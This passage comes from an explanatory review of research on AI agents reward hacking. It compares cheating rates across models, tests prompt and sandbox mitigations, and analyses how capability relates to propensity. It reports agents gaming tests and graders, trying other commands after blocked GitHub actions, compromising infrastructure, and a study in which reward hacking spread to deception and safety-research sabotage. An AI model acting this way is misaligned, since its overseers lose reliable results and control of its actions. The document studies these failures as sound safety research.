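Thaman compares two models built from the same base. After initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of evaluations and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a large gap in all four groups of tasks. The shared base rules out many other explanations, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, and Thaman calls the comparison observational.

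Better experimental evidence comes from researchers who deliberately taught models to cheat. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues that trained models on a large set of harmless reward hacks and found that they then used new ones in other settings. Rogero summarises an Anthropic study in which learning to reward hack also made deception and sabotage of safety research much more common. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable reduced this spread, though later work found gaps in the method. These studies show that training on shortcuts can lead to broader misbehaviour, but not how much it contributed to any particular incident.

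### Instructions

The hundredfold drop that OpenAI saw with the prompt and scaffold from one of its products suggests that instructions can have a large effect. But its technical report identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another, and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. OpenAI also changed the prompt and scaffold together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the prompt alone.

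A hundredfold reduction may still leave a problem when many agents are running. If 3% of agents had compromised infrastructure before, 0.03% would do so afterwards, or about six in a batch of 20,000. In July, one agent's message was enough to start a board that 1,200 others joined.

Experiments that changed only the prompt's wording have had very mixed results. On one set of impossible programming problems, Zhong and colleagues rewrote the prompt and reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. A similar change made much less difference on the larger software tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under a loose prompt and 54% under a strict one.

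Prasad and colleagues found that their warning reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points on average. Most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the warning. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without). The agents mostly had the relevant knowledge. In the runs where both judges found reward hacking, six of the seven models showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

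Rogero reports results from a 2025 METR experiment that tested four alternatives to the original prompt. The original led to reward hacking in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer "likely intended". All the published rates are multiples of five, so the samples were probably small, and the increase to 95% may be noise. But the rate was at least 70% with all four alternatives.

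This may be partly because an instruction works better when it tells the agent what to do if the honest route fails. All four of Zhong and colleagues' prompts forbade the agent to modify the tests, including the one that led to 92% cheating, but the prompt that led to the least cheating also told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Prasad and colleagues' warning ruled out certain methods but left the agent with the same goal of raising its public score. The results of offering agents a way out also suggest that such instructions help, but no study here tested the idea across several kinds of task.

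Closing unintended routes has worked more consistently than asking agents not to use them. Thaman removed unnecessary files, protected the grading code and added checks on intermediate steps. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Zhong and colleagues got cheating close to zero by hiding the tests, but honest performance suffered. These experiments cover routes the designers already knew about, and agents may look for others. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands.

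### Do more capable agents take more unintended routes?

There is a simple argument that more capable agents will take more unintended routes, provided they are just as willing to use the gaps they find. To use a gap in a sandbox or a grader, an agent has to notice it and work out how to exploit it, and a more capable agent will manage both more often.

On ImpossibleBench's larger software tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor also found more cheating among more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

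AISI found no such correlation on its security tasks, and Ivanov saw no clear trend on the quiz. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse, with smaller gaps for models that score higher on a general knowledge test. Their result is weak evidence about willingness, because stronger models are also better at building programs whose parts work together. All of these comparisons are correlational, because the models also differ in their training and nobody has varied capability alone.

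Thaman's figures show that models that are about equally capable can differ in how often they cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks and o3 completed 87.9%. Opus 4.5 never cheated on these tasks, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of evaluations.

The conflicting trends are easier to reconcile if the rate of unintended routes, *r*, is split into three parts:

*r* = *a* × *f* × *u*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent reaches a point where a shortcut offers something the intended solution doesn't, *f* is the chance that it then finds a usable shortcut, and *u* is the chance that it uses it. Greater capability should raise *f*. On a task that can be solved as intended, it should often lower *a*, because the agent more often succeeds without a shortcut. Propensity is *u*, which depends on training and instructions and could rise or fall.

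In an invented example, a weaker agent has *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, and a stronger one has *a* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.6. If both use half the shortcuts they find (*u* = 0.5), their rates are 8% and 9%, too close for a test of ordinary size to distinguish. On an impossible task, *a* is 1 for both, and the rates become 10% and 30%. The rate could therefore rise with capability on a benchmark of impossible tasks but show no detectable rise on a benchmark of ordinary ones. If better training lowers the stronger agent's *u* to 0.1, however, its rate on the impossible task falls to 6%, below the weaker agent's 10%.

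The argument about capability is therefore sound about finding routes, but incomplete as a prediction of how often agents will take them. It may become a better prediction in practice, because people give more capable agents harder work. Those agents then lose the advantage of solving more tasks honestly, and *a* stays high.

Harm could also grow while the rate stays steady. AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often. A count of runs would not show the added damage, because copying an answer from a web page and breaking into a company each count as one run.
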